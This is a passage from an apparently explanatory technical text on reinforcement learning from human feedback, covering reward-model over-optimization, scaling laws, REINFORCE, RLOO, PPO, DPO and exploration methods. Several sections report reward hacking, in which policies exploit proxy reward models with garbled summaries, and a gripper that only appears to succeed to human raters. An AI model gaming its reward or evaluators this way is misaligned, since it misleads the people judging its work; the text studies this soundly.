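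Later datasets contained more conversation. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had workers at the AI company Anthropic talk with a model and choose between two replies at each step. The data therefore included people's reactions to the model's replies, which InstructGPT's single responses lacked, but each judgment was still about the next reply. The reward model in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) took the earlier turns as input and gave the response a single score. Meta's comparisons averaged 3.9 turns per dialogue, compared with 1.0 in the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues.

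Bai and colleagues asked workers to pick the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations but the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Ordinary conversations tended to get better as they went on, while the harmful ones tended to get worse. This made the harmful conversations useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching a model good behaviour.

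### Too much training against one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when a policy moves too far from its starting point. They trained several policies against the third-generation reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with those written by Reddit users. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, labelers liked them less and less, even though the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

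The policy that moved furthest from the supervised model had a KL divergence from it of 250 nats. A summary had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token, which means a typical token was at least 180 times more probable under this policy than under the supervised model. One summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and many ended with pleas for help in the same misspelled phrases, whatever the post was about. The summaries still conveyed roughly what the posts said.

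The label counts help explain the failure. The PPO summaries in the third reward model's training data came from a policy only 1.8 nats from its starting point. No earlier policy had produced strings of misspelled complaints, so nothing in the data showed that they were bad. The frozen reward models on Atari had failed in a similar way.

A more moderate policy is harder to assess. The reward model agreed with labelers about 70% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, but 62% of the time on pairs from the final feedback-trained model of the same size. The policy may have moved beyond the range where the reward model was reliable. But labelers also agreed less with each other, about 60% of the time instead of 71%, so the summaries may simply have become harder to tell apart.

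Over-optimization can occur at ordinary settings too. Huang and colleagues trained their smallest model, with a billion parameters, several times with a penalty weight of 0.05. Two of the runs ended at about 50 and 85 nats, and the resulting policies wrote words without spaces between them. A GPT judge preferred their summaries to the Reddit users' less than 20% of the time. Yet these two runs had higher total rewards than the others, even after subtracting the penalty. At 50 nats the penalty was only $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$ points, so a policy could increase its total reward by writing bad text that the reward model overrated by more than that.

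### Measuring over-optimization

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers treated its scores as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a proxy and could check the gold score at any time.

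They used two ways of optimizing a proxy's score. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This requires no training, and its KL divergence from the original model is approximately $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

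The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The constant $a$ measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and $b$ measures how quickly errors in the proxy begin to outweigh the benefits. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

For example, let $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ in the formula for reinforcement learning. The gold score peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1 = 1.5$, which puts $d$ at about 4.5 and the KL divergence at about 20 nats. At that point the policy has gained 1.8 points. If training continues to about 148 nats, the entire gain disappears. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to find the peak.

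Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so their policies could train further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one started at a higher quality and had less room to improve.

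Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. A penalized policy stayed closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence its gold score was no higher than that of a policy trained without a penalty. Its proxy score was higher, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores was wider. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty can keep a policy from moving too far from its starting point, but it doesn't improve the policy's responses at a given divergence.

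They also used the formula to estimate the value of replacing the reward model between rounds. Suppose a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Adding up the gains gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The extra gain is $b\,d\log k$. In the example, one run to 148 nats gains nothing, while four rounds over the same total distance gain about 6.8 points. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The calculation also implies that gains would grow without limit as rounds are added, which can't be true, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down for very short rounds. New reward models wouldn't help with the errors that $a$ captures, such as random noise in the scores, which are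 present from the start.

The experiment also can't reproduce cases in which people choose something that only looks good, such as the robot gripper in front of the camera, because the gold model that stands in for human judgment is correct by definition.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on the comparisons themselves. They use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If a trained policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward up to a constant for each prompt:

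$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}.$$

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant, so the policy can serve as its own reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

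Gao and colleagues had not found a neat formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Each term corresponds to a limit on selection. Optimizing by $K$ nats is roughly like choosing the best of $e^K$ responses. If response quality is normally distributed, the best of $n$ responses exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, which gives $\sqrt{2K}$ when $n = e^K$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization can't reliably select better responses.

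Adding labels therefore increases the room for optimization only slowly. Doubling the number of labels allows only about $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ more nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over this range, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The formula fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They selected and reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Their theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs to label doesn't know which responses are good. Labeling the current policy's answers breaks this assumption, because training has already selected those answers for high scores. The formula therefore applies more directly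 to a reward model trained once than to one that researchers keep updating.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

Some developers did keep updating their reward models. In 2022, the same year as InstructGPT, Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies roughly every week. Workers chose between responses from the latest policies, and their choices became training data for the next versions. Bai and colleagues called this "online" training, though weekly rounds would usually count as batched training.

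"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) measured the risk of relying on a single reward model by splitting a set of comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. A policy was then trained to maximize the first model's scores, and the second model scored the same policy's outputs as a check. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave increasingly higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can only detect errors that the two models don't share. If workers in both halves had preferred longer answers, for example, both models would have learned to overrate length.

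Weekly updates clearly improved the assistant in the workers' judgment. The updates also improved the data, because better policies produced more high-quality answers. A reward model that has seen only mediocre answers has little basis for choosing between two good ones, so the new data should help it judge the next policy's answers. To check whether the improvement came only from having more data, Bai and colleagues also ran a comparison with dataset size and other settings held fixed, and they report that it supported their conclusion.

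Meta also collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, in weekly batches, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers unlike those it was trained on, so annotators compared answers from the latest models before each new version. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model can be less accurate when the two conflict.

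For most of these rounds, Meta used a method it called rejection sampling instead of PPO. The model generated several answers to each prompt, and it was then trained to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. This explores more answers per prompt than PPO, which generated only one, but all the answers come from the policy as it was at the start of the round. In PPO, each update changes the policy that generates the next answers. After the fourth version, Meta used both methods, starting PPO from the model that rejection sampling had produced.

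Because the third version learned only from the second version's answers, it became worse at some things, such as writing poems that rhyme. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The 2017 Atari system discarded its oldest comparisons, but a chat model's early answers can still be the best examples of a skill that later rounds of training don't cover.

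## Why a response can be treated as one action, and what that leaves out

The InstructGPT paper describes its training environment as a bandit, meaning that the whole response is one action, yet its PPO training treated each token as an action and used a value network to predict the final score from unfinished text. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination a contradiction. The average update is the same under both descriptions, but they differ in how noisy the updates are and in what can go wrong when a network estimates part of them.

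### Two gradients with the same average

When the corridor was a bandit problem, the robot went left, because its only action was choosing a door and the boxes were no longer part of the problem. Suppose the robot instead commits to one of three complete plans before it moves. Without discounting, going left is worth 3 coins, going right and opening the full box is worth 6, and going right and opening the empty box is worth 1. This is also a bandit problem, but now the best action is the plan with the full box. Treating the problem as a bandit problem loses nothing if the action includes everything the robot will do.

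A language model's response is a complete plan in this sense. Let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ be the response and $s_t$ the prompt $x$ plus the text before token $t$. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

In the response-level view, the expected reward for a prompt is $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

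$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Every token gets the same weight, the score of the whole response. This way of estimating the gradient is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992.

In the token-level view, the weight of a token is $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$, the expected return after writing it. With a discount factor of 1 and a single reward at the end, this is the average final score over all the ways the model might finish the response:

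$$Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid s_t, y_t\big].$$

REINFORCE uses the score of one such ending instead of the average. Over many responses the endings average out, so the two gradients have the same expectation. For example, if the robot picks each door and each box half the time, the right door has a $Q$ of $(6+1)/2 = 3.5$. REINFORCE gives the right door a weight of 6 on half of the robot's visits and 1 on the other half, which also averages 3.5.

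The KL penalty doesn't change this result. It makes $R$ depend on the policy's weights, which adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$ to the gradient, but that term is zero because probabilities sum to 1.

The one-action view is older than chat models. In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) traces it to machine translation, where researchers treated a whole translated sentence as one action. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between that work and RLHF.

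### What a value network changes

When the robot goes right and opens the empty box, REINFORCE gives the door the same low weight as the box, although only the box was a mistake. Such errors cancel out over many runs but make each update noisy. A baseline $b(s_t)$ reduces the noise. The algorithm subtracts it from the score, and because the baseline doesn't depend on the token that comes next, it has no effect on the average:

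$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = b(s_t)\,\nabla \sum_{y_t} \pi(y_t \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

A value network that serves only as a baseline therefore changes only the variance, even if its estimates are badly wrong.

PPO usually also lets the value network stand in for part of the outcome. It computes the advantage of a token as

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

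where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, all the value estimates except $V(s_t)$ cancel, and what remains is the actual outcome minus a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is cut off after one step and everything later comes from the network's prediction. If that prediction is wrong, the gradient is wrong on average too.

Suppose the value network correctly predicts 3.25 coins at the start of the corridor but predicts only 1 more coin in the right-hand room, where the true average is 2.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the right door gets an advantage of $1 + 1 - 3.25 = -1.25$ and the left door gets $3 - 3.25 = -0.25$. The robot learns to go left, although the right door is better on average. With $\lambda = 1$, the right door's advantage averages $3.5 - 3.25 = 0.25$, which is correct.

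Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$. In a 48-token summary, the gap between the final score and the value network's last prediction counts toward the first token's credit with a weight of $0.95^{47}$, or about 9%. In a 300-token answer the weight would be about 0.00002%, so the credit for early tokens would depend almost entirely on the value network. The Atari agents of 2017 relied on value estimates even more, since A2C used only five rewards before switching to the estimate. There was little alternative, because the game never ended and so had no final outcome.

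### REINFORCE against PPO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models need this machinery in *Back to Basics*. They first varied $\lambda$ while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The reward was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each reduction, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Turning off PPO's clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy, did no harm. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss in a typical batch.

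The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of training start from different policies. A random network spreads its probability over every action, so its gradient estimates vary widely, and a biased but steadier estimate can be better. A pretrained model that has also learned from demonstrations puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Its gradient estimates already have low variance, so accepting bias to reduce the variance further helps very little.

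They then compared PPO with methods that treat the response as one action. One was REINFORCE with the average reward over all of training as its baseline. Another was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each:

$$\hat A_i = R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x, y_j).$$

If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. RLOO needs no value network, because the scores of the other responses indicate how well the policy usually does on that prompt.

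For a closer comparison, Ahmadian and colleagues also ran a "vanilla" policy gradient, which is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping. It still treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for every partial response. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the reference summaries or, in the dialogue data, with the responses people had preferred. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model's response.

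| Method | Action | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | none sampled | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

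Comparing the rows for REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient is the best test of the one-action view. Both methods estimate the same gradient without bias. They differ mainly in that the vanilla policy gradient uses an extra network to learn a separate baseline for each partial response. REINFORCE did as well or slightly better in all three settings, so the extra network brought no visible benefit.

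RLOO's lead over PPO is much larger but harder to interpret, since it also comes from sampling several responses per prompt. The 32-point gap on Llama probably overstates PPO's weakness. PPO's responses on Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests something went wrong in the PPO runs. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check GPT-4's judgments against people's or study over-optimization.

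They also tested a method that imitates only the best of the $k$ responses, much like Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2. RLOO beat this method in every setting with the same number of samples. Random noise in the rewards also hurt RLOO less, because a method that learns only from the highest-scoring response does much worse when noise gives the wrong response the highest score.

### DPO: no sampling and no separate reward model

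All of these methods generate responses during training and ask a reward model to score them. Direct preference optimization removes both steps, because the policy serves as its own reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the reward implied by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and put it into the Bradley–Terry model. The unknown constant in that reward, $\beta \log Z(x)$, would take a sum over all possible responses to compute, but it cancels between two responses to the same prompt. If $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

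$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. Both responses are already in the dataset, so training only has to compute their probabilities under two models. It never generates a new response.

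Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ by 3 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2. The difference in implied reward is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the policy's predicted probability that the person prefers $y_w$ is 62%. The strength of the next update is proportional to the remaining 38%. That remainder was 50% at the start of training, and it would be 62% if the rejected response had the higher implied reward by the same margin, so DPO learns most from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

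With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did as well or better at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Ahmadian and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO on dialogue but slightly worse on summaries, and worse than RLOO on both.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. *From r to Q* explains why this happens so often. Averaged over responses from the reference model $\rho$,

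$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \pi),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Researchers commonly prepare the reference model by having it imitate the preferred responses, and the average then falls for exactly those responses. The probability moves to text that may not appear in any comparison. RLOO would sample some of that text and score it, but DPO gets no feedback on it, and how much this matters in practice depends on how well the dataset covers what the trained policy writes.

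### The case for looking inside the response

The two gradients are equal on average, but that doesn't determine how many samples it takes to estimate them. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{1410}$ responses of 300 tokens, and a single score gives very little information about which tokens were good.

Suppose each of 300 tokens independently adds or subtracts about 1 point, and only the total is scored. The total varies by about $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$ points, which hides the effect of any one token. Averaging over roughly 300 responses would reduce the noise to the size of that effect, while a separate score for each token would show the effect without averaging. Ahmadian and colleagues argue, in effect, that most tokens aren't real choices. If only 20 of the 300 are, the noise is about 4.5 points and 20 responses are enough.

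*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) makes a more formal case for token-level rewards. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that sees only total scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. With a score for every token, the paper puts the number at $A^{\xi+1}$, where $\xi$ is small if a strong model would write the best response fairly often. (This count seems to leave out a factor of up to $H$, but the gap remains enormous.) Similarly, a lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but ten tries are enough if each dial clicks at its correct digit.

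But the clicks are extra information. The proof shows that feedback on each token is valuable, not that a learner gains anything by treating the same final score as part of a token-level problem. It also assumes that the learner can't generalize from one response to similar ones, though neural networks often do.

People don't rate individual tokens, so the practical question is whether token-level credit can come from comparisons of whole responses. *From r to Q* shows that DPO already produces something like it. For the best policy under the KL penalty,

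$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value from a partial response, after subtracting the penalty. If the only reward comes at the end, the log-ratio of any earlier token is simply the change in $V^*$ that the token causes. Adding these up over a response cancels every value except the one at the start, which equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. The result is the same loss as before. DPO can therefore learn token-level credit even though its original derivation treats the response as one action.

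The evidence that DPO training can identify the wrong tokens in a response in practice is mostly a few examples. In one, Rafailov and colleagues altered a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave the wrong tokens low implied rewards, while the rewards for the other tokens stayed about the same. They also tried beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step instead of one. Five beams raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 10% to 15%. More beams led to very long summaries and worse results, a sign of over-optimization.

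Zhong and colleagues used DPO's token-level credit to train a second policy. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO, then uses PPO to train the policy. The policy gets a reward at every token, based on the log-ratio between the DPO model and the reference model, plus a conventional score at the end. They tested RTO on Llama-3-8B and varied where in the response they applied the DPO reward. Scores are percentage win rates on two automatically judged chat benchmarks, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

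| Method | Where the DPO reward goes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | not used | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| Delayed | all on the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Reward shaping | every token, with the total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data and went on improving after PPO had levelled off.

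The last row matters most for the one-action view. Subtracting the total DPO reward at the end of each response makes the DPO rewards sum to zero, so the objective is the same as with the conventional score alone. With $\lambda = 1$, token $t$ would get the final score minus the DPO rewards of the tokens before it. Those rewards depend only on text already written, so they would act as another baseline and could change only the variance. Yet the method did about 8 points better than PPO on AlpacaEval 2. A token-level reward can evidently make learning much more efficient without changing the objective.

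It is less clear how much rewards along the way would help the simpler methods. When PPO uses $\lambda$ below 1, early tokens in a long answer get little direct credit from the final score, and rewards along the way help make up for that. REINFORCE and RLOO don't have this problem, and the benchmark comparison doesn't include them. The PPO run also used a different reward model, with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, though the smaller one was presumably worse.

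### Atari is deterministic too

Ahmadian and colleagues justify the bandit view by noting that appending a token has only one possible result. That can't be the whole reason, because the Atari emulator is also largely deterministic. From the same starting point, the same button presses produce the same game unless researchers deliberately add randomness. Without that randomness, one could also call a complete game a single action, since it is a list of button presses with a known result.

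REINFORCE doesn't require a deterministic environment, because the environment's dynamics drop out of the policy gradient whether or not they are random. Weighting every move in a dice game by the final result still gives the right gradient on average.

DPO requires deterministic transitions. Zhong and colleagues show that with random transitions, the sum of a trajectory's log-ratios contains an extra term for luck, the difference between the expected value of each next state and the value of the state that actually followed. The term is zero when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, DPO could favor actions that led to good outcomes only by chance.

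Even on a perfectly deterministic emulator, DPO would not work directly with the 2017 clips. For a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$, the log-ratios add up to

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\rho(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

Two responses to the same prompt have the same $V^*(s_0)$, and $V^*(s_n)$ is zero because the text is finished. Two Atari clips start in different situations and stop in the middle of the game, so both terms remain. Contrastive preference learning, a related method that *From r to Q* discusses, avoids this problem by assuming that people judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues had proposed. Regret already includes the change in value from the start of a clip to its end.

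An Atari agent can't predict where a ball will be, for example, so it needs to see each new screen before it chooses its next action. In text generation, the dynamics are known before training starts. A partial response contains only the prompt and tokens the model has picked itself, so choosing token by token gives the model no information it would lack if it chose the whole response at once.

A training system can also return exactly to any point in a text by giving the model the same words again. RLOO returns to the prompt to get several comparable responses, and beam search returns to points in the middle of a response. An Atari emulator can save and reload its state too. Salimans and Chen used this, but the 2017 system did not.

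Nothing outside the model reacts before the response is finished. If a user or a web page replied halfway through, the reply would bring new information, and the model could no longer choose the whole response in advance. The response also doesn't affect the next prompt, which is the same after a terrible answer as after a good one, whereas an Atari agent that loses its last life has to start the game again.

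These differences make it accurate to treat a response as one action, and short episodes and a good starting policy make it practical. REINFORCE could in principle train an Atari agent from the total score of each game, but it would credit each button press using a score that thousands of other presses had also influenced.

### "Just barely RL"

Two well-known critiques go further and question whether such training is really reinforcement learning. Their reasons are quite different.

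In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected to the reward used in RLHF. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was trained on the actual goal of winning. Karpathy imagines a version in which people choose which of two board positions they like better, a reward model learns from 100,000 such choices, and the program is trained to score highly on that model. He argues that people's impressions could be misleading and, worse, that the program would soon find positions that the reward model wrongly scores very highly. Adding these positions to the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because the program would find others. He concludes that RLHF can't be run for long, though he still finds it useful because people can pick a good poem more easily than they can write one.

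This objection does not depend on how many actions an episode contains. Karpathy's imaginary Go program would resemble the Atari agents of 2017, which made thousands of moves and planned ahead but also learned from a model of people's choices. His pessimism about adding new examples fits poorly with the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues, where continued labelling corrected exploits. However, most of those labels came from a program with access to the true score.

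Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, object instead to how the training problem is structured. They studied the training behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematical problems where a program checks the final answer, so the reward is close to the "actual" kind that Karpathy wanted. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then gives every token in the answer that same advantage. They argue that this reduces the problem to a contextual bandit and the algorithm to a form of supervised learning.

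To test this, they sampled answers from the current model, raised the probability of the correct ones and lowered that of the wrong ones, with equal weights. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 91.5% this way, compared with 92.1% for GRPO and 91.8% for PPO with its value network. The gap was larger on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 66%, compared with 71% for GRPO. When it learned from correct answers alone, it reached 54%.

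These results are good evidence that token-level credit added little on such problems. They give less support to the claim that no reinforcement learning is involved, because the "supervised" method is essentially REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1. It still generates answers and learns from their outcomes, including the failures.

Samineni and colleagues also blame equal credit for the long answers this training produces. However, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, which the derivation of REINFORCE doesn't require. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in one of 1,000, so the model has less reason to avoid long wrong answers than short ones. Without the division, every token would get −1 whatever the length. In their Countdown experiment, the answers that grew longer were mainly wrong ones. A later variant,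 Dr. GRPO, drops the division but still gives the whole answer a single score.

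## Exploration and fresh feedback in language models, 2023–2026

A language model has to explore however the training algorithm divides credit among tokens, because it gets human feedback only on its own responses, as *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out. For a chat model, exploring can mean writing varied answers to a prompt, finding good answers that the model almost never gives, or choosing which answers to show people so that their labels improve the reward model most. Pretraining supplies most of the variety, because a pretrained model can write many readable answers to the same question by sampling. In the experiments in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues let the model choose only among its five most probable tokens at each step, and its answers still differed enough to be worth comparing.

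### Answers the starting model almost never gives

Sampling doesn't help much with rare answers. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer, say an unusually clear explanation, once in a million responses. In a run of a million episodes, the length Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, such an answer has a 63% chance of appearing. People are less likely to see one, because a set of 60,000 comparisons contains only 120,000 responses, which lowers the chance to 11%. Without a label, the reward model's score for the answer is an extrapolation, and even if the score is right, a single sample barely changes the policy.

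The KL penalty imposes a separate limit, since an answer with probability zero in the reference model keeps probability zero. A language model normally gives every token some tiny probability, so exact zeros are unusual, but they occur if sampling is restricted to the top five tokens. For answers that are rare but possible, a smaller penalty weight $\beta$ allows the best policy to give them often, but doesn't make them easier to find.

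Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how much this can slow learning. They study online DPO, which in each round gets a label for two answers from the current policy and then refits the policy to all the labels so far. Their example has a single prompt with two possible answers. For small $\beta$, with some starting models, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying well short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds with $\beta = 0.02$, and 134,000 with $\beta = 0.01$.

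Reasoning models can have a similar problem. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that one reward based on the probability of the reference answer produces no learning if that probability starts near zero.

### An exploration bonus for DPO

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 99.9% of the time and a better answer, B, the rest of the time. Nearly every comparison is then between A and A. In those comparisons, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy and the labels do not make B more likely.

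Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds one term to the loss. In round $i$, it gets a label for one answer from the current policy and one answer, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model $\rho$. The next policy is the one that minimizes

$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

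The first sum, weighted by $\alpha$, is the exploration bonus, and the second is the usual DPO loss. Minimizing the first sum makes the reference model's typical answers less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers. In the example, this shifts the policy from A towards B, and the next rounds compare B with A. If people prefer A, the DPO loss lowers B's probability again.

Xie and colleagues describe this as optimism in the face of uncertainty. For the best policy, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\rho)$ equals an answer's reward minus $V^*$, the best value achievable for that prompt. Lowering the probability of a typical answer therefore amounts to assuming that $V^*$ is higher and that a better answer is available. If that assumption is wrong, the new labels correct it.

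They prove that after $T$ rounds, with high probability, the best policy found so far falls short of the optimum by at most about

$$(V + R)\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ is a limit on the rewards that the policies imply, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. Unlike the result for online DPO, the bound doesn't explode as $\beta$ gets small.

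The coverability, $C$, measures how different the policies' answers can be. It is the largest factor by which any policy gives any answer more often than a fixed reference distribution does, with that distribution chosen to make the factor as small as possible. With two possible answers, a 50/50 distribution keeps $C$ at 2 or below. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and answers of length $H$, $C$ could be as large as $A^H$, which would make the guarantee useless. The guarantee helps only if the policies a network can represent are similar enough to keep $C$ small, which is hard to check for a real language model.

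The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the best policy is among those considered, and that the algorithm finds the exact minimum in every round, although the loss isn't convex. The factor $e^{2R}$ is already about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The proof further assumes that no policy changes an answer's probability by more than a factor of $e^{V/\beta}$. Under this assumption, an answer that the initial model can't give remains impossible, even though the abstract describes exploration "outside the support of the initial model". XPO can still reach extremely rare answers, which is probably what matters in practice.

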